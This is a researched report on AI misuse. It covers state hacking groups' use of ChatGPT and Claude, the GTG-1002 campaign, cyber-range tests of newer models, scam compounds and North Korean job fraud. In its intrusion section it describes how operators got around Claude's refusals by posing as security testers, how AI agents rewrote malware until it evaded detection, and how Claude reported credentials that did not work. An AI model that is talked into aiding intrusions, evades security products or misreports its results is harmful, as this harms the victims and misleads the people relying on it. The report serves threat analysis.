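The operators in Phish and Scripts wrote in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. They used ChatGPT to write polite phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and to repair their malware. They were still careless, leaving implausible contact details in their email signatures and encrypting their malware's traffic with a simple, unchanging key.

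### AI in real intrusions

In November 2025, five months after OpenAI published these cases, Anthropic reported one in which a model carried out a much larger share of the work. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected in mid-September, named GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

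The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands itself. The operators chose a target, and their software divided the attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. The operators got around Claude's refusals by posing as employees of security companies testing a client's defenses. Claude then mapped the network, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. This resembles the loop that the Panda-linked user had researched a few months earlier, though Anthropic does not connect the two.

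Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Humans decided when to move from scanning to attacking, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

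Claude was also unreliable. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved.

This campaign shows the weakness of OpenAI's test. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools, and Anthropic wrote that the group's custom software focused on integration "rather than novel capabilities". An investigator who asked only whether the group had gained something not publicly available might have answered no, even though the AI did most of the group's work.

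GTG-1002 was unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of the users (560) had used Claude to develop malware, as ScopeCreep's developer used ChatGPT. Only 54 had used it to spread from one computer to others inside a network they had already entered (lateral movement).

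Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. The share of users with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the researchers included only accounts for which they had enough detail. The score includes the model's contribution, which OpenAI's verdicts don't, but it measures concern and does not show what the users would have managed without Claude.

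In September 2026 Anthropic went further and defined uplift as the additional harm that AI makes possible, judged by speed, scale and depth. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. When the products detected it, the agents rewrote and retested the malware until they no longer did. By contrast, ScopeCreep's developer had worked on evading antivirus software one conversation at a time.

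The clearest example of speed involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic judged that campaigns like those in its report would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is an expert estimate, because nobody ran the same campaigns without AI.

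Another case goes beyond anything in OpenAI's 2025 reports. Chinese-speaking operators had Claude search security products for flaws around the clock, and it found several previously unknown ones. Public sources can't contain a flaw that nobody has reported, so OpenAI's conclusion about the Panda groups would not apply here. The operators might still have found some of the flaws without Claude. Two of the operators were undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering, and one of these students had interned at a security company.

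Anthropic's cases show that, about a year after the June 2025 report, some attackers were getting kinds of help from AI that OpenAI had not found among its own users. Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they aren't evidence of what most hackers do with AI.

### What newer models can do in tests

Tests can show a model's abilities before any attacker has used them. The most striking results are in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the AI Security Institute published on 1 December 2026. The institute, part of the British government, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish.

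In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, a small and weakly defended network. According to the AI Security Institute, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Zero Energy is much harder because it has stronger security controls and its designers did not plant a way in for the model to find.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges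 before.

The conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to block hacking requests in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might notice an intruder during those 15 hours. But GTG-1002 talked Claude into helping with real attacks while Claude's safeguards were on, so an attacker may not always need a model without safeguards.

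Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the highest category, "Elite".

The AI Security Institute also estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. At that rate, the tasks would become about 14 times longer in the 18 months between OpenAI's June 2025 report and the Zero Energy results.

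The attackers that Anthropic described in September 2026 used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models. So we cannot tell from the tests how much help attackers are getting now, or from the known attacks how much the best models could give them.

OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability as "Critical". By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

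## How ChatGPT served the Wrong Number task scam and fraudulent job applicants

The two remaining cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report both involve fake employment. The Wrong Number scammers offered people jobs that did not exist. In the other case, people who may have been working for North Korea applied for real jobs under false identities. ChatGPT was useful to both groups because it is good at holding convincing conversations, which they had to do, often in a foreign language.

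### From text message to payment

In a task scam, the victim pays to collect earnings that do not exist. OpenAI divided Wrong Number into three stages: making contact (the "ping"), building enthusiasm (the "zing"), and taking the money (the "sting").

The ping was a cold message, such as the text that reached an OpenAI investigator. The scammers sent another to eight phone numbers at once, and one recipient left the group immediately. Posing as employers, they offered more than $5 per TikTok like. OpenAI found sellers on online marketplaces charging less than $10 for 1,000 likes, so the scammers were offering more than 500 times the going rate.

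ChatGPT wrote the text that the investigator received. Recipients who followed its instructions moved to WhatsApp, where the scammers passed them to a "mentor" on Telegram. ChatGPT does not seem to have written the first messages on these apps, which were routine introductions that the scammers could send unchanged to any recruit. The model became more useful once recruits replied with questions.

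During the zing, the scammers used ChatGPT to translate chats that mixed task instructions with encouragement about earnings and bonuses. They showed some recruits a running total of what they had "earned" or sent them a small real payment. They encouraged others to bring in new members, sometimes by hosting dinners. In at least one case, a user had ChatGPT write an entire conversation in which several invented people discussed how much they were making.

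Another operation, also likely in Cambodia, built its scam around such conversations. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that anyone who joined the operation's WhatsApp group soon saw about six accounts discussing investments. One posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block.

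The Wrong Number scammers took money from recruits in several ways. Some recruits had to pay a deposit of up to several hundred dollars soon after joining. Others had to pay a "handling fee", or buy cryptocurrency and send it to a "merchant" who would supposedly reimburse them. In one Telegram message, the scammers asked for only £20. According to public reports that OpenAI cites, some of the companies used part of new recruits' fees to pay existing "employees" just enough to keep them involved. This may be why OpenAI found real people defending the companies on social media.

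OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes how scammers in a similar operation that February made the payment seem reasonable. A "recruiter" advertised remote work for as much as $300 a day. A "mentor" gave the target a training account and had them submit 25 to 35 five-star reviews of luxury brands each day, while the account balance rose quickly. Once the balance was large enough, the mentor demanded an "activation fee" before the target could withdraw anything, and if necessary urged them to borrow from friends or family. By then the target may have thought of the balance as their own money, and of the fee as small compared with what they would lose by refusing. If they paid, the mentor invented a reason for another payment.

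Refund demands and online complaints show that some people paid the Wrong Number scammers, but OpenAI did not say how many victims there were or how much they lost in total.

### Translation in both directions

Most of the Wrong Number requests were for translation between Chinese and English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda or Haitian Creole. The operators typically translated an incoming message into Chinese, wrote a reply in Chinese, and translated it back, so the same staff could work in all six languages.

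This suggests that the scam reached well beyond the UK. The summary on OpenAI's later web page, *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), mentions only UK targets, but OpenAI also links to a Spanish-language warning about one of the supposed employers, Hyesung Advertising, in Central America. The languages don't show how many people replied in each place.

A wider choice of targets matters because most people don't fall for these scams. OpenAI thought the February operation probably had a low success rate, since many targets were highly skeptical and some stopped replying. A scam like that depends on many conversations, and each one takes work.

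ChatGPT's main advantage over free translation tools was probably that it could also adjust tone and suggest what to write next. OpenAI did not try to measure this advantage, but people who have worked in scam compounds have described it.

### What scam workers say

Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan, had expected a customer service job in Bangkok. He says he was abducted on arrival and spent four months in KK Park, a guarded compound in Myanmar. He told Reuters, in an interview published in Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), that scammers there used ChatGPT more than any other AI tool, and that many used the free version.

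Okindo posed as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean farmer and tried to persuade American real estate agents to invest in cryptocurrency. He used ChatGPT for local expressions, and when an agent asked about the housing market in a particular town, he pasted the question into ChatGPT and used the answer. His bosses required at least 10 conversations at a time, and they beat workers or shocked them with electric batons for missing their targets.

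Reuters could not verify his full account, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from such compounds. A Burmese man who had worked in another compound told Reuters that ChatGPT let him court dozens of people at once.

A larger set of interviews supports these accounts. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer builds a relationship with the victim and then steers them into a fake investment. Most of the insiders were low-level workers who had survived trafficking. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They mainly used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from a pasted chat history.

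In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust, mostly by text. A language model could in principle do much of this work. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to a model.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46 percent and the human partners 18 percent. The difference was about six people, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better.

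The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, including one from OpenAI. The filters detected none of these conversations, which look friendly and harmless until someone asks for money.

### Scams with more automation

In February 2026, OpenAI described a partly automated scam called Date Bait. The operators, very likely in Cambodia, ran social media ads for a fake dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis". They aimed the ads at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, and directed him to Telegram.

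In the dating scam, human operators used ChatGPT alongside automated messages. They sent targets to a fake dating platform whose feed showed messages congratulating invented clients on winning prizes. A "mentor" then pressed each man to complete a series of paid "missions", each more expensive than the last. The scammers called the final and largest demand the "kill". In one letter, they asked for 20.5 million rupiah to correct a supposed data error. OpenAI's caption converts this to $12,000, but it was worth about $1,200.

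OpenAI's evidence that Date Bait was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month" is weaker than that phrase suggests. The scammers' own messages indicated that they were in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. The hundreds of targets may also include people who never lost money. OpenAI thought the targeted ads were probably a key reason people responded, so even here it is hard to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the advertising.

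The Date Bait operators also used ChatGPT to run their business, translating messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and producing daily reports with an estimated "kill" value for each target. One user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

Another operation used ChatGPT to manage people who may have been held against their will. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a network, found through a lead from WhatsApp, that was probably in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. The scammers ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated police to demand fines. They used ChatGPT to translate and write messages, and also to generate images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations, which a translation tool could not have done.

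Users in the network also kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. They made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and visas. The Record's *OpenAI: Cambodian scam centers used ChatGPT to lure Indian nationals* reports that the advertisements were aimed at people in India. OpenAI estimated from the messages that the scammers may have contacted hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned people who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm these losses and did not know the total.

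### People who use ChatGPT to spot scams

ChatGPT also helps potential victims. In an October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that people used it to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it for scams. OpenAI had seen people identify scams this way millions of times a month, and for every scam operation in the report, ChatGPT had helped someone recognize the scam.

The estimate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists. OpenAI did not explain how it counted either kind of use. One scam message can go to thousands of people, while someone who pastes in a suspicious text is usually checking only for themselves. Some people who check would have ignored the text anyway, and others may have asked only after paying. The figures also imply that scammers use ChatGPT at least several hundred thousand times a month, because they put scam checks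 at millions a month and at most three times the number of uses for scams.

### The fraudulent job applicants

OpenAI's only evidence connecting the users in the job-application case to North Korea was that their methods resembled those of North Korean schemes, in which workers take remote technology jobs under false names and send their pay to the state. The US Treasury has said these schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*.

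OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) separates the users into core operators, who organized the scheme, and contractors, who probably worked for them. The core operators tried to automate résumé writing. Their scripts repeatedly combined a job description with a list of skills and an invented person, and had ChatGPT write a matching work history, education and references. In February 2025, OpenAI had seen similar actors create such identities by hand. The core operators also looked into building software to track their applications and wrote advertisements to recruit contractors in different parts of the world.

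The contractors used ChatGPT to complete applications. They also seem to have used it to write to the core operators about their pay and which identity to use. ChatGPT completed coding assignments and answered questions from applications and live interviews. Users uploaded a résumé so the answers would fit the invented career. Some of the people posing as applicants may have been in Africa.

A successful applicant still needed a company laptop, which the employer would normally send to an address in the country where the applicant claimed to live. The core operators had ChatGPT write text for recruiting people in the United States to receive the laptops, which the operators or contractors would control from abroad. They also asked how to make the laptops appear to be in the right country and researched ways to get past identity checks on live video. OpenAI did not report whether any of this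 worked, which it could not have judged without information from others, such as the employers.

### Workers who may not be able to do the job

OpenAI mostly saw people trying to get hired. In a threat report published that August, Anthropic (2025) described what similar workers did after they were hired. It attributed its case to North Korea and estimated that about 80 percent of the workers' use of Claude was consistent with having a job. Work on the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61 percent of their activity, other programming and scripting 26 percent, and interview preparation 10 percent.

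Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude, yet passed technical interviews and satisfied their employers. Anthropic's illustrative prompts include a question about how to use Outlook and another about what a colleague meant by "our first picnic of the season". North Korea had previously trained such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic thought AI had removed this limit and that each worker could now probably hold several jobs at once.

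If this is right, it is one of the clearest examples of AI giving an actor a new capability. OpenAI's comparison with public resources might not reveal this, because programming courses are also public.

The evidence that the workers depend completely on AI is not conclusive. Anthropic could see what the workers asked Claude, but not the work they did without it. Many competent programmers now have AI write most of their code, and their chats might look similar. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning issued by several governments in July 2026, states that these workers "often possess high-level skills". Each description may be true of some workers, especially if AI has let North Korea add less skilled people to a skilled workforce.

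Fraudulent job schemes can also make up for a missing skill by hiring someone who has it, instead of using AI. McKenzie (2026), in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, followed a recruit called Jasmine who had no technical skills and had never been to an interview. A North Korean group hired her as a "caller" because she could speak English, and she attended interviews and client meetings while others did the technical work. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated a different group, which relied on AI for interviews and on an American "laptop farm", where someone keeps many company laptops running for workers abroad.

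Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) supports the view that AI makes these schemes cheaper to run at scale, because it helps workers invent identities and maintain them for a long time. But the groups still need people to receive and look after the laptops. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged 14 people with helping North Korean workers get jobs at American companies, and authorities seized 187 devices (Reddy, *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms*, 2026).
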